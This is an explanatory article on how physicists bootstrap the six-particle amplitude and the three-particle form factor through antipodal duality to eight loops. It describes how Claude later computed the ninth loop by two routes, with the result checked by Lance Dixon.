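The **collinear limit** fixes it. As v goes to 0, the one-loop form factor has to approach −ln²v − ln²d. In the same limit a becomes 1/(vd), c becomes d/v, e becomes 1/v and f becomes 1/d. The two words that begin with b cancel, and the other four add up to k(ln²v + ln²d). So k = −1, and no unknowns are left:

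−a ⊗ e − a ⊗ f − b ⊗ d − b ⊗ f − c ⊗ d − c ⊗ e

This is the symbol in Dixon and colleagues. To recover the function, notice that bc = 1/u², so the two words ending in d combine into 2 u ⊗ d. That is the symbol of 2 Li₂(1 − 1/u), and the whole function is

2 Li₂(1 − 1/u) + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/v) + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/w)

Apart from the factor of 2 and the meaning of the variables, this is the one-loop hexagon formula.

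The final step is slightly circular at one loop, because the value in the collinear limit comes from the known one-loop answer. It isn't circular at higher loops, because the limit of the L-loop form factor must equal 1/L! times the Lth power of the one-loop limit. At two loops the bootstrap starts with 48 candidate symbols. Symmetry reduces them to 11, the last-entry condition to five, and a condition on repeated branch cuts to two. The collinear limit removes both of those.

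The form factor has only two variables and six letters, but it has more candidates than the six-particle amplitude because a function of two variables has to satisfy only one integrability condition, while a function of three has to satisfy three. For words 12 letters long, there are 34,219 candidate symbols for the form factor and about 3,700 candidate functions for the amplitude. High loop orders are manageable because the form factor's words have very few possible endings: three independent last letters, six last pairs, 12 last triples and 24 endings of four letters. Physicists build beginnings from the front and endings from the back, then join them in the middle, which is the step that takes the most computation. At eight loops, these endings and the symmetry left 191 unknowns. The condition on branch cuts and the collinear limit reduced them to six, and the leading flux-tube terms removed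 the rest.

Most of the rules about endings are observations. Physicists see which endings occur at each finished loop and assume in the next calculation that there are no others. The form factor's rules about neighbors are observations too. They resemble the Steinmann relations, but Dixon and colleagues could not derive them from the physics of the form factor. The researchers later found a reason for these rules in the six-particle amplitude.

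### Reading the words backwards

Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2021), in *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors*, noticed that the two quantities are related. Take the symbol of the form factor at any loop order, reverse every word and swap the letters according to a fixed table. The result is the symbol of the MHV six-particle amplitude at the same loop order, on part of its range. They called the relation antipodal duality, after the antipode, the mathematical operation that reverses the words. (The antipode also flips the sign of words with an odd number of letters, but the words here always have an even number.)

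The amplitude's letters â to f̂ have the same definitions as a to f, with hats on the variables. The table is:

a → d̂, b → ê, c → f̂

d → √â, e → √b̂, f → √ĉ

The one-loop answer shows how it works. Reversing −b ⊗ d gives −d ⊗ b, and the table turns this into −√â ⊗ ê. A square root halves a logarithm, so the result is −½ â ⊗ ê. The other five words work the same way, and the total is

−½ (â ⊗ ê + â ⊗ f̂ + b̂ ⊗ d̂ + b̂ ⊗ f̂ + ĉ ⊗ d̂ + ĉ ⊗ ê)

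This is the symbol of the one-loop hexagon amplitude from the first section.

The swap also fits the rules for which letters can begin and end a word. It turns the letters that can begin a form-factor word into letters that can end an amplitude word, and vice versa. This is physically strange because first letters describe branch cuts and last letters describe derivatives, so the branch cuts of one quantity contain the derivatives of the other. Dixon and colleagues knew of no physical meaning for the antipode and called its appearance here "doubly bizarre".

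The variables are related by

û = vw / ((1 − v)(1 − w)), v̂ = wu / ((1 − w)(1 − u)), ŵ = uv / ((1 − u)(1 − v))

For example, the point u = v = w = 1/3 corresponds to û = v̂ = ŵ = 1/4. The form factor has only two independent variables and the amplitude has three, so the map can reach only a surface in the amplitude's range. That surface is where

Δ = (1 − û − v̂ − ŵ)² − 4ûv̂ŵ = 0

At û = v̂ = ŵ = 1/4, for instance, both terms are 1/16. On this surface, each momentum is the opposite of the one three places further around the hexagon. Mirror reflection changes the sign of √Δ, which makes no difference when Δ is zero, so physicists call this the parity-preserving surface. The letters y_u, y_v and y_w all equal 1 there. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, they drop out of the symbol, leaving six letters on both sides.

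### Getting the rest of the amplitude

To recover the full amplitude, physicists have to find the words that contain y letters. Dixon and Liu did this at eight loops. After reversing the form factor's symbol, they used the amplitude's rules about neighboring letters to work out the rest from the words they knew. One of these rules gives û followed by y_u the same coefficient as y_u followed by û. They went through the last five letters in stages, according to where the y letters stood, which kept most stages to a few thousand unknowns and the largest to 58,128.

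The form factor contains no information about functions that vanish on the whole surface, so the result is unique only if no allowed function does. No such function exists with up to ten letters, so the form factor completely determines the amplitude's symbol through five loops. There is one at six loops, three at seven and nine at eight. The one at six loops is Z, the same function that survived the collinear and multi-Regge limits in the direct bootstrap. Symmetry reduced the nine at eight loops to three, and Dixon and Liu fixed two of their coefficients from the amplitude's behavior near the origin, where physicists have a formula for all loops.

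Dixon and Liu fixed the last one while restoring the constants that the symbol leaves out. The duality is only partly useful for these constants. It can't predict any term that contains a power of π², because mathematicians haven't defined the antipode for iπ. Dixon and Liu started with 53,033 unknown constants. Symmetry and the rules for neighboring letters reduced these to 65, and the collinear limit reduced them to 17. The formula at the origin and a small amount of flux-tube data determined the rest.

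The result then agreed with predictions that hadn't gone into it, including the multi-Regge limit and the rest of the order-T flux-tube terms.

### Is the duality proved?

Nobody has proved the duality. The main evidence is that by 2021 physicists had computed both quantities through seven loops without using it, and the symbols match at every order, including all 92,954,568 terms at seven loops. At eight loops Dixon and Liu assumed the duality to get the amplitude, so the comparison is less direct, but a failure would probably have shown up in the other limits.

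The duality also explains patterns that physicists had noticed but not understood. Translating the Steinmann relations for the amplitude through the table and reversing them gives the previously unexplained rules about neighboring letters in the form factor. Dixon and colleagues had also counted 279 independent eight-letter endings in the form factor, which correspond to eight-letter beginnings without y letters in the amplitude. The usual rules allow 282 of those beginnings, and the flux-tube expansion excludes three, leaving 279.

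A larger pattern offers a partial explanation. The four-particle form factor is antipodally dual to itself. It reduces to the three-particle form factor in one limit and to the six-particle amplitude in another, and the self-duality exchanges the two limits. But when Dixon and Liu wrote in 2023, the self-duality had been established only at two loops, while the relation it would explain had been established at many more. Basso, Dixon and Tumanov suggest in *The Three-Point Form Factor of Tr φ³ to Six Loops* (2024) that the six-particle amplitude might be involved only by coincidence, because it happens to describe one limit of the four-particle form factor. They had looked for a similar partner for a different form factor, but the natural candidate, the NMHV six-particle amplitude, didn't fit.

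Patterns in this theory have broken down at high loop orders before. Physicists once conjectured a relation between the MHV amplitude and the NMHV amplitude with one loop fewer. It held through five loops but failed at six, where it would have given Z the wrong coefficient. Antipodal duality has held through seven loops, but that doesn't guarantee it holds at nine, so a calculation that relies on it also needs checks that don't assume the duality. Dixon and Li wrote in June 2026 that the duality was still "not well understood", but they expected it to be indispensable for going beyond eight loops.

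## Why had the record stayed at eight loops?

A three-year gap between results is normal for this amplitude. Dixon and Liu published the eight-loop answer in August 2023, and von Hippel issued his challenge in August 2026. Among the earlier results, the symbol at three loops came in 2011, four loops in 2014, five in 2016, and six and seven together in 2019. Dixon co-wrote all of these papers. The group that sets these records is small, so progress depends partly on what its members choose to work on.

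But the ninth loop was also a much bigger calculation than the eighth. Physicists had faced the same difficulty at each earlier loop, and each time they found a new rule or source of data that kept the work manageable.

### What made each step possible

The three-loop calculation relied on a guess that the nine letters of the two-loop answer would still be enough. The four-loop calculation needed more information about the amplitude's limits. Benjamin Basso, Amit Sever and Pedro Vieira supplied it in 2013, when they showed how to calculate the flux-tube expansion at any value of the coupling. The Steinmann relations then made the five-loop calculation possible.

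For six and seven loops, *Six-Gluon Amplitudes* applied the Steinmann relations to every pair of neighboring letters and added a pattern called the coaction principle. If you cut every word of every known amplitude after its fifth letter and collect the functions that these beginnings describe, the collection grows with the loop order at first but stops growing at around five loops. The same happens for other lengths, so physicists assume that amplitudes at higher loops will draw on the same collections. This narrows the possible answers mostly by restricting the constants that the symbol leaves out. For instance, ζ₄ and ζ₆ can appear on their own in these collections, while ζ₂ and ζ₃ can't. The pattern holds only after you divide the amplitude by one more function of the coupling, which the team worked out loop by loop.

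To compute the eight-loop amplitude, Dixon and Liu started from the form factor and used antipodal duality. Dixon and colleagues had predicted in 2022 that this would take considerably less linear algebra than computing the amplitude from scratch. They had just extended the form factor from five loops to eight, using new rules about which letters can be neighbors and how words can end.

Even reversing the words took a lot of work. Dixon and Liu never wrote out the whole symbol at once. They sorted the form factor's words by their last three letters. Symmetry left four independent groups, each with between 36 million and 95 million 13-letter beginnings. They reversed these in pieces, then counted the terms in the amplitude's symbol. The total was 1,671,656,292, the same as in the form factor, so they hadn't lost any words.

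### How fast the problem grows

The table gives the size of the form factor at each loop order. The form factor's symbol has the same number of terms as the amplitude's on the parity-preserving surface. The full amplitude has more terms because it also includes words with y letters. The term counts up to seven loops are from *Transforming the Bootstrap* and Dixon's group, and the other columns are from Dixon and colleagues.

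| Loops | Letters per word | Candidate symbols | Unknowns left after symmetry and known endings | Terms in the answer | Growth in terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 5 | 12 | 2× |
| 3 | 6 | 249 | 9 | 636 | 53× |
| 4 | 8 | 1,290 | 20 | about 11,200 | 18× |
| 5 | 10 | 6,654 | 44 | about 264,000 | 24× |
| 6 | 12 | 34,219 | 86 | about 4.9 million | 19× |
| 7 | 14 | not counted | 191 | about 93 million | 19× |
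| 8 | 16 | not counted | 191 | about 1.67 billion | 18× |

The number of terms has grown 18- or 19-fold at each of the last three steps. Another factor of 18 would give about 30 billion terms at nine loops.

The number of candidates grows more slowly, by a factor of about five per loop. The numbers in the next column hardly grow between seven and eight loops, because each finished loop supplies new rules about endings.

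### What stood in the way at nine loops

Memory made the calculation harder but was probably not the main obstacle. An 18-letter word from a six-letter alphabet fits into eight bytes. With another eight for its coefficient, 30 billion terms would take up about half a terabyte, which is a lot of memory but an ordinary amount of disk space. Physicists also rarely need the full list. Dixon and colleagues store only the beginnings that go with 93 independent eight-letter endings. In this form the eight-loop symbol takes up 154 megabytes, and if it grew 18-fold it would still be under three gigabytes.

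The form factor didn't seem to be short of rules either. At seven loops, 70 unknowns were left after the collinear limit, and removing them took three layers of flux-tube data. At eight loops, only six were left, and the first layer was enough. Dixon and colleagues attributed this to the many new rules about endings they had found at seven loops. They had found a similar number at eight, so they expected nine loops to need just as little flux-tube data. They also suggested taking further endings from the duality, which might make that data almost unnecessary.

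The number of equations and unknowns was a more serious problem. When physicists join the form factor's beginnings to its endings, each pairing adds one unknown. The list of beginnings grows about 2.3-fold with each extra letter and the list of endings about 1.8-fold. A new loop adds one letter to each, so the number of pairings roughly quadruples. At eight loops, 1,290 beginnings and 279 endings make about 360,000 pairings, which suggests around 1.5 million at nine. Systems of this size are solvable only because most of the coefficients in each equation are zero. But eliminating an unknown from the other equations tends to replace zeros with nonzero coefficients, so the amount of computation can rise much faster than the number of unknowns.

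Recovering the rest of the amplitude from the form factor would also be harder at nine loops. Physicists had a complete catalog of the amplitude's functions only up to weight 11, and Dixon and Liu had to settle its last six constants themselves. The catalog left five letters of each word to handle separately at eight loops, and it would leave seven at nine. Solving for everything at once at eight loops would have involved 236,175 unknowns, so Dixon and Liu worked in stages. The number of independent endings grows about 2.6-fold per letter, so solving for everything at once at nine loops would involve roughly 1.5 million unknowns. If the work were divided into similar stages, the largest stage might have about 300,000 unknowns.

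The duality also could not fix the coefficients of functions that vanish on the whole parity-preserving surface, and nobody could know in advance how many of these there would be at nine loops. Flux-tube data could fix them, but only at second order. Dixon and Liu described that calculation as computationally difficult and had managed to avoid it at eight loops.

Besides the computing, someone had to plan a sequence of stages like Dixon and Liu's for longer words, write the code, and find out which shortcuts still worked.

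Dixon's April 2026 talk fits with the equations being the bottleneck. He said that physicists didn't know most of the symbol at the next loop order, but did know all the linear relations it had to satisfy. There were "too many" equations, and his group was looking for more efficient ways to solve them.

### What the earlier calculations needed

The papers mostly describe the computing in terms of the size of the problem. At six and seven loops, the team worked out the multi-Regge limit of every function in their catalog up to weight 11 and matched the results to a list of 3,259 simpler functions. For the form factor, Dixon and colleagues used SPASM, a program for solving equations in which most coefficients are zero, and IRIDIS, a computing cluster at the University of Southampton.

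Dixon and Liu could solve most of their stages with exact fractions. They had to work with remainders only for the largest, which had 58,128 unknowns. Nearly all the denominators divided 9 × 2²⁶, which made the fractions easier to recover afterwards. They also wrote out the catalog's functions as words only up to nine letters, because the table for 11 letters would have been too large.

None of these figures is a running time, so they don't translate directly into processor hours or a budget for nine loops.

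In the most recent comparison, from June 2026, Dixon and Li reported the form factor for a different operator, tr φ³, at eight loops. Physicists had previously known it to six. (φ is one of the theory's scalar fields, and the form factor dual to the six-particle amplitude belongs to tr φ².) They joined 1,495 beginnings to 403 endings, which gave 602,485 unknowns, including those for the constants that the symbol leaves out. They solved the system with Li's program, SparseRREF. The symbol's 504,153 coefficients were all whole numbers in the right representation, and a single ten-digit prime was enough to recover the entire answer.

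So by mid-2026 physicists had solved a system of the same general kind about 40% as large as the one nine loops seemed to need. This suggests that existing methods could reach the ninth loop, though difficulty can grow much faster than the size of the system. The tr φ³ result didn't directly help with the nine-loop amplitude, because antipodal duality doesn't connect the two.

### Training transformers on the symbol

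Another option was to predict the answer without solving all the equations. The symbol is a long text in a small alphabet, and language models are good at finding patterns in text. Dixon and Matthias Wilhelm, who had worked on the form factor, tried this with machine-learning researchers including François Charton of Meta and Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin.

They trained very small transformers, with 4.5 million to 245 million adjustable parameters. Transformers are the type of neural network behind language models. One half of the network reads the word and the other half writes its coefficient, starting with the sign and then giving the size in blocks of three digits. In the first experiment, the group trained a model on part of the six-loop symbol and tested it on words it hadn't seen. After 200 rounds of training, it predicted more than 98% of the coefficients correctly.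 It learned their sizes before their signs.

Some of that accuracy could come from easy rules, such as the symmetry that gives several words the same coefficient. So the group also trained models on a compressed version of the symbol that left out many of these repetitions. The models still did very well, but they had to be larger.

This doesn't solve the problem of the next loop, because the model had learned from six-loop coefficients to predict other six-loop coefficients. At nine loops there were none to learn from. An accuracy of 98% on 30 billion terms would also leave 600 million wrong coefficients, although the known relations could help to find them.

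An experiment the group calls "strike-out" came closer to what they needed. Removing any two letters from a word at L loops leaves a word of the right length for L − 1 loops. There are L(2L − 1) ways to remove them, or 66 at six loops. The group had a model predict the coefficient of the longer word from the coefficients of these shorter ones. It succeeded, so there must be some relation between one loop order and the next. But it needed plenty of examples from both orders, so this model couldn't be used at a loop order where no coefficients were known either.

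In April 2026 the group was training models on the linear relations, which physicists know at every loop order, instead of on individual coefficients. On his next slide, Dixon listed other amplitudes and form factors from the theory as possible data, then asked "Will this work?" and "How about for QCD?"

### Patterns that hold at every loop

The group also looked for formulas that would give some coefficients at every loop order, which they could then use as starting data for a model. The simplest is for the word that begins with a and continues with only f's. From one loop to five, its coefficient is

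−2, 8, −96, 1,920, −53,760

(Dixon takes a, b and c to be the square roots of the letters defined earlier, which is why the first number is −2 and not −1.) These numbers follow the formula

c_L = (−2)ᴸ (2L − 2)! / (L − 1)!

and the coefficients at six, seven and eight loops agree with it. At nine loops it gives −265,686,220,800.

Humans found most of these patterns. Wilhelm found others, including some that the humans had missed, with PySR, a program that searches for formulas to fit a list of numbers. In hundreds of similar sequences, the first eight letters are arbitrary and the rest are all f's. Each sequence is given by a known factor times a cubic polynomial in L. The group fits the cubic's four coefficients to the results from five, six, seven and eight loops. That uses all the data, so the ninth loop would be the first test for any one of these sequences.

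The strike-out experiments inspired some recursive formulas too. For one family of words,

c_L(abbbdd…) = (36 − 8L) c_{L−1}(abbbdd…) − 16 c_{L−1}(abbddd…)

where the dots stand for more d's.

Dixon and Li found a more complete pattern for the leading discontinuity of tr φ³, the part of the form factor with the highest power of a logarithm near the collinear limit. At L loops, the words in this part have only L letters, each either A or C. A rule gives the coefficient of any word in terms of shorter words from lower loops. If a word ends in CA, you delete that C, look up the remaining word's coefficient at the previous loop order and multiply it by 2L. The word AA has coefficient −1 at two loops, so ACA has coefficient 6 × (−1) = −6 at three. Words that end in several A's need one more term. Dixon and Li worked out the leading discontinuity to ten loops from the flux-tube formula and read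 the rule off the results.

These formulas are exact as far as anyone has checked, but they cover a tiny part of the symbol. A few hundred sequences supply a few hundred coefficients, or a few thousand with symmetry, out of probably 30 billion, so the formulas are more useful for checking an answer than for finding one.

### How much did the field want the ninth loop?

Several physicists clearly regarded nine loops as the next goal. Dixon and Li end their paper by looking ahead to it. They joke that nine loops and six legs, or particles, would make 15, a reference to Loops and Legs, the conference where they presented the paper. In his April talk, Dixon said that physicists had enough relations to check any symbol an AI might propose, and called this a "Challenge to the AI community". Volovich's choice of the eight-loop results as a benchmark also suggests that people outside Dixon's group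 admired the record. Dixon and colleagues thought their form factor calculation might have reached the highest loop order yet for a quantity with more than one variable in a realistic kind of four-dimensional theory.

But the physicists who set the records generally gave more weight to other questions in their papers. In their conclusions, Dixon and Liu propose using their method for amplitudes with more particles and don't mention a ninth loop. Dixon and colleagues discuss nine loops briefly, but they call the extension to more particles "especially interesting" and want to know why antipodal duality holds. Von Hippel and his coauthors on the six- and seven-loop paper hoped to apply their techniques to less symmetric theories. None of these papers presents the ninth loop as settling a major question by itself.

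The approximate numerical value of the nine-loop amplitude was also fairly easy to predict. At the point where all three cross ratios equal 1, the seven-loop amplitude is −13.58 times the six-loop one, and the eight-loop amplitude is −13.88 times the seven-loop one. The ratio is moving slowly toward the expected −16, so a physicist in 2026 could have guessed about −14.1 for the next step. People looking for an all-loop formula need the exact coefficients, which are much harder to guess.

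## How did Claude compute the ninth loop, and what did it produce?

Two physicists at Anthropic, Liam Fitzpatrick and Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, gave the nine-loop problem to Claude after reading von Hippel's challenge. They contacted Dixon only once they had an answer, although von Hippel had expected the company to talk to Dixon first. At the end of August 2026, about three weeks after the challenge, they told von Hippel that Claude had solved the problem.

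They ran Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for long research tasks that need code and other tools. The run lasted several days, according to 张 (2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Claude is a transformer, like the small networks that Dixon's group had trained on the symbol. Dixon guesses that it is about a million times larger, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). The small networks predicted coefficients from patterns in other coefficients, whereas Claude wrote programs that set up and solved the bootstrap equations.

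### One sentence and a request for reports

The prompt was one sentence long. In 新智元's Chinese version, the task is to compute the six-particle, or hexagon, amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills at nine loops. So the physicists specified the planar limit, which von Hippel had left out. They didn't specify a method, which helicities to calculate, or whether the symbol would be enough.

In a further message, the person prompting Claude said they were going to sleep and would be away for the next few hours. They told Claude to keep going unless someone told it to stop, and to report its progress every four to six hours for the rest of the run. That meant four to six reports a day over several days, each of which gave the physicists a chance to step in.

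张 describes the run as largely unsupervised and mentions no instruction after the prompt except the one about reports. 新智元 likewise records no correction or hint. Claude did the calculation twice, by different routes, and neither account makes clear whose idea the second calculation was. If a human asked for it, that would be a modest intervention but still a scientific judgment, since a second route is the obvious way to catch mistakes in the first. Humans also chose the problem, which had a well-documented method.

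The evidence for this degree of autonomy comes from Anthropic's own staff. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that he hasn't seen the model's logs and would ask for them if he had a reason to be suspicious. He isn't suspicious because the physicists could look up details on the spot when he asked, didn't seem to be pushing a polished message, and described roughly what he would have expected Claude Science to be able to do. He adds that the model is public, so other scientists will soon try similar problems and notice if Anthropic exaggerated.

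Anthropic paid von Hippel for his guest post, at about the middle of his usual range for journalism. He had told the company that he would give his own opinion and accept only light edits, and he signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement. He is therefore a fairly credible witness to what the physicists told him, but he didn't watch the run. Dixon later checked the answer, but that check doesn't show how much help Claude had, so the claim that Claude worked almost alone has weaker support than the result itself.

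The claim is still plausible, partly because errors in a bootstrap are usually much easier to notice than the one in Schwartz's project with an earlier Claude model, where an expert took hours to find a wrong formula. In a bootstrap, a wrong sign in one of the rules will typically leave the equations with no solution. 新智元 reports that Dixon compared the calculation to building a house of cards or baking a soufflé, because a single slip in the code ruins the whole thing. This makes the work hard, but it also gives a program running overnight a clear signal when something has gone wrong, without a physicist there to point it out.

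A program meant to find the nine-loop answer can also be tested at lower loops. It should find the four-loop answer, for example, and physicists have put the earlier answers online. SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*, the data page of Dixon's group, has everything needed to specify the MHV amplitude through seven loops, and an 80-megabyte catalog of functions up to weight 11. *Symbol Representation of the Three Gluon Form Factor* (2024) provides the symbol from one to five loops in one file and has further files for higher loops. A physicist writing new code would normally start by reproducing results like these.

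### The direct route

*Six-Gluon Amplitudes*, the 2019 paper that von Hippel co-wrote, takes the direct route, which looks for the amplitude among the functions of all three cross ratios without using the form factor. Claude programmed this route in Python with SymPy, an open-source algebra library, according to 新智元. SymPy can work with symbols and keep fractions such as 1/3 exact. It is a general tool that many students know, whereas Dixon's group had used specialized programs for its largest systems of equations.

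At one loop, the whole route is short enough to follow by hand:

1. **Write down the words.** The first letter is â, b̂ or ĉ, and the second can be any of the nine letters, which makes 27 words.
2. **Apply the Steinmann rule.** Two different letters from â, b̂ and ĉ can't be neighbors. This removes six words and leaves 21.
3. **Require integrability.** Only six independent combinations are symbols of actual functions. They belong to ln²â, ln²b̂ and ln²ĉ, and to the dilogarithms Li₂(1 − 1/û), Li₂(1 − 1/v̂) and Li₂(1 − 1/ŵ).
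4. **Apply symmetry.** Swapping the cross ratios can't change the answer, so the three squared logarithms must have the same coefficient, and so must the three dilogarithms. Two unknowns are left.
5. **Check the last letter.** The symbol of ln²â ends in â, which an MHV word can't do. The squared logarithms drop out, and one unknown is left.
6. **Take the collinear limit.** This sets the remaining coefficient to 1.

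The result is the one-loop hexagon amplitude from the first section.

At nine loops the words have 18 letters, and the third step becomes unmanageable. To go from one weight to the next, a program attaches each of the nine letters to every function on its current list, gives each combination an unknown coefficient, and solves for the combinations that obey the rules. The solutions form the next list. The published catalog stops at weight 11, so Claude had to cover another seven letters. Physicists have usually handled such a gap by also working inward from the end of the word, where the last-entry rules leave few options.

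Once the candidates exist, choosing among them is much less work. 新智元 doesn't give the number of unknowns for this route, but it can be roughly estimated from published counts. The number of candidate functions grew from 372 at four loops to about 3,692 at six, slightly more than tripling with each loop. At that rate, there would be around 100,000 at nine loops. Symmetry and the last-entry rule left about 6% of the candidates at six loops, and the same share at nine would be six or seven thousand. The growth was already slowing by six loops, so the true numbers may be lower.

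The collinear and multi-Regge limits then remove most of what is left. Claude presumably needed some flux-tube data for the rest, as physicists did at six loops.

This route doesn't use antipodal duality, so it would give the right answer even if the duality failed at nine loops. It also uses all nine letters and isn't limited to special values of the momenta.

### The form-factor route

For the second calculation, Claude extended the method Dixon and Liu had used to reach eight loops by one more loop. It first computed the three-particle form factor, then turned it into the amplitude by reversing the words. According to 新智元, this required no Feynman integrals because the bootstrap turns the problem into one very large system of linear equations.

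In its first form, the system had about 1.85 million unknowns and was too large for the computer's memory. The size follows from counts that Dixon and colleagues had published. There are 6,654 candidate beginnings with ten letters and 279 known endings with eight. Joining every beginning to every ending gives words of 18 letters, with one unknown for each pairing:

6,654 × 279 = 1,856,466

This matches the reported figure so closely that the figure probably comes from it, so Claude seems to have started from the standard method and kept the endings physicists already knew from lower loops.

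Memory runs short because coefficients that were zero become nonzero as the program eliminates unknowns. In the worst case, 1.85 million equations in as many unknowns would have 3.4 trillion nonzero coefficients, which take up about 27 terabytes at eight bytes each.

Claude then used symmetry and antipodal duality to reduce the number of unknowns to about 76,000. In the worst case, a system of that size takes up about 46 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. The amount of arithmetic falls even more, because in the worst case it grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. A system with 24 times fewer unknowns therefore needs about 14,000 times fewer steps.

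Symmetry accounts for part of the reduction. The three particles can be relabeled in six ways without changing the form factor, so most of the unknowns come in groups of six that determine each other. That would reduce the 1.85 million unknowns to about 310,000. The remaining factor of four presumably came from the duality, which 新智元 says Claude used to "guess" part of the answer in advance.

Such a guess is possible because the duality turns the end of a form-factor word into the beginning of an amplitude word, and physicists have a catalog of those beginnings up to 11 letters. Someone who trusts the duality can therefore replace the form factor's eight-letter endings with 11-letter ones and need beginnings of only seven letters. The list of beginnings grows faster with each letter than the list of endings, so moving one letter from the beginning to the ending removes about a fifth of the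 pairings, and moving three would remove roughly half. The actual reduction was larger, so Claude probably used the duality for more than lengthening the endings.

A wrong guess could have excluded the true answer from the remaining candidates. In that case, the other rules would most likely have contradicted each other and left no solution. Instead, they eliminated the 76,000 unknowns round by round until exactly one solution remained. This is some evidence that the duality holds at nine loops, although the calculation assumed the duality.

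A system with 76,000 unknowns was no longer unusual by 2026. In June, Dixon and Li had reported solving one about eight times as large for the other form factor, and the largest stage in Dixon and Liu's eight-loop calculation had been about three-quarters as large. The difficult part was reducing the 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000, after which physicists' existing methods could do the rest.

### Solving equations with remainders

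According to 新智元, Claude solved the form-factor system entirely in whole numbers and could repeat the calculation with several large primes. Ordinary decimals wouldn't have worked because of rounding errors. A program solves a system of linear equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from another until each unknown stands alone. Storing 1/3 as 0.3333333333333333 introduces a tiny error, which can grow large over billions of subtractions. The worst problems arise when coefficients cancel. If a coefficient that should be exactly zero comes out as 0.0000000001, the program can't determine whether the equation merely repeats earlier ones or determines another unknown, and a wrong decision changes the answer completely.

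Exact fractions solve this problem, but their numerators and denominators can grow to hundreds of digits during the calculation, even when the final answer is short.

Arithmetic with remainders avoids both. The program picks a prime number and replaces every number with its remainder after division by that prime. For example, suppose the prime is 101 and the equation is 3x = 2. Since 3 × 34 = 102 leaves a remainder of 1, the number 34 acts as 1/3, and x = 2 × 34 = 68. There is no rounding, and no remainder exceeds 100. The divisor has to be prime because otherwise some nonzero remainders would have no reciprocal.

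To recover ordinary fractions, the program looks for a small numerator and denominator that fit the remainder. Here 3 × 68 = 204, which leaves a remainder of 2, so x = 2/3. No other fraction fits if both numbers are at most 7. Larger primes allow larger numerators and denominators, and in practice people use primes with ten digits or more.

Sometimes one prime isn't enough even for whole numbers. The pattern that Dixon's group found for the word that begins with a and continues with f's gives −265,686,220,800 at nine loops. A ten-digit prime can't identify this number, because many other numbers of similar size leave the same remainder. A second prime rules the others out. For example, 19 is the only number from 0 to 76 that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7 and 8 when divided by 11. In the same way, two ten-digit primes can identify any number of up to about 18 digits.

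Repeating the calculation with a different prime also helps catch coefficients that were wrongly treated as zero. The program makes this mistake when a nonzero coefficient happens to be a multiple of the prime, which is very unlikely to happen again with a different prime. But this check can't find a rule that the programmer entered wrongly, since the wrong rule would give the same wrong answer with every prime.

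### Thirty billion terms

The last step was to reverse the form factor's words and swap their letters to get the amplitude. The result has more than 30 billion terms "on one slice", in 新智元's wording, which is 18 times the 1.67 billion at eight loops. The number of terms grew by the same factor from seven loops to eight.

Nobody has to store or compare the answer in that form. 张 reports that the two routes agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, far fewer than 30 billion. These are probably coefficients of a compressed version, in which each number belongs to a combination of words rather than a single word. Dixon's group has long published its results this way, and Claude delivered its answer in a format the group had established, which Dixon joked was a courtesy to them.

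### What the answer covers

The "slice" is the parity-preserving surface. The October 2026 review *The Disordered Universe 2025* still describes antipodal duality as a conjecture that applies to the amplitude only on this surface. To get the rest of the amplitude by this route, someone would have to recover the words with y letters, as Dixon and Liu did at eight loops.

The direct route doesn't have this restriction, so it can give the amplitude for all momenta. The whole symbol must have more than the 30 billion terms it has on the surface.

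Both calculations gave the MHV amplitude. An answer they share has to be MHV, because no known version of the duality turns this form factor into the NMHV amplitude. Computing the NMHV amplitude at nine loops would be a separate project with more loops left to compute, since SLAC's data page has it only through six. Claude was asked for "the" six-particle amplitude, which most people in the field would probably take to mean the MHV one unless told otherwise. It is the simpler of the two, and the one for which Dixon's group had its eight-loop record.

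It's less clear whether Claude found the complete function or only its symbol. 新智元 and 张 give the result's size in terms and coefficients, which describe a symbol. Neither mentions the constants that a symbol leaves out, which took substantial extra work to find at eight loops. On the data page, a complete answer includes the amplitude's derivatives and its value at the point where all three cross ratios equal 1, and a symbol alone doesn't determine that value. These accounts therefore support only a nine-loop symbol, though physicists looking for patterns across loops mostly study symbols.

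According to 张, the files from the calculation are on Zenodo, a public repository for research data.

### How much of the method was Claude's own?

Most of the method came from papers Dixon and his collaborators had already published. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that the problem has a "clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". The problem turned out not to need the new technique he had expected. Dixon also says Claude used his group's methods. According to 新智元, he thinks Claude may now understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his coauthors. The 2019 paper contains the direct route, and the 2023 paper contains the detour through the form factor.

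These papers supplied the alphabet, the rules about neighboring letters, the limits, and the table for reversing words. The group also routinely used remainders to solve large systems of equations.

The reduction from 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000 is the step most likely to have been Claude's own idea. 新智元 says Claude made this change when it ran out of memory. But Dixon and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that the duality could supply further endings for the form factor at nine loops. They hoped this would reduce the flux-tube data needed, whereas Claude used the duality to make the system smaller. If Claude had come across their suggestion, its contribution was to see that the same trick would help with a different problem. That is a useful step that a good graduate student might have made, but not a new principle. A firmer judgment would require checking the logs for what Claude had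 read and what else it tried.

Claude wrote the programs from scratch, according to 新智元, and this was a large part of the work needed to get from the published recipe to a ninth loop. Someone had to turn rules scattered over a decade of papers into consistent conventions, decide on the order of the steps, notice that the first system was too big, and find a smaller one. Von Hippel stresses that the recipe isn't easy, and he expects others to be surprised that Claude Science can follow it without much guidance. He mostly wasn't surprised, because he had seen what people were doing with such systems and thought the good ones could already follow a recipe like this reliably.

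Dixon makes a similar distinction. He calls it a huge win that language models can carry out the complicated recipes physicists have devised and organize the calculation. He would be more deeply affected by a model that came up with new physical principles before humans did, and Claude did not do that in either of its routes.

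## Is the answer correct, and did anyone else reach it?

Claude's nine-loop answer is almost certainly correct. Lance Dixon, whose group held the eight-loop record, checked it for about two weeks and concluded that it was right. Claude also calculated the answer in two different ways, and the results agree. A Chinese group led by Song He reached nine loops at about the same time with its own method, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two answers.

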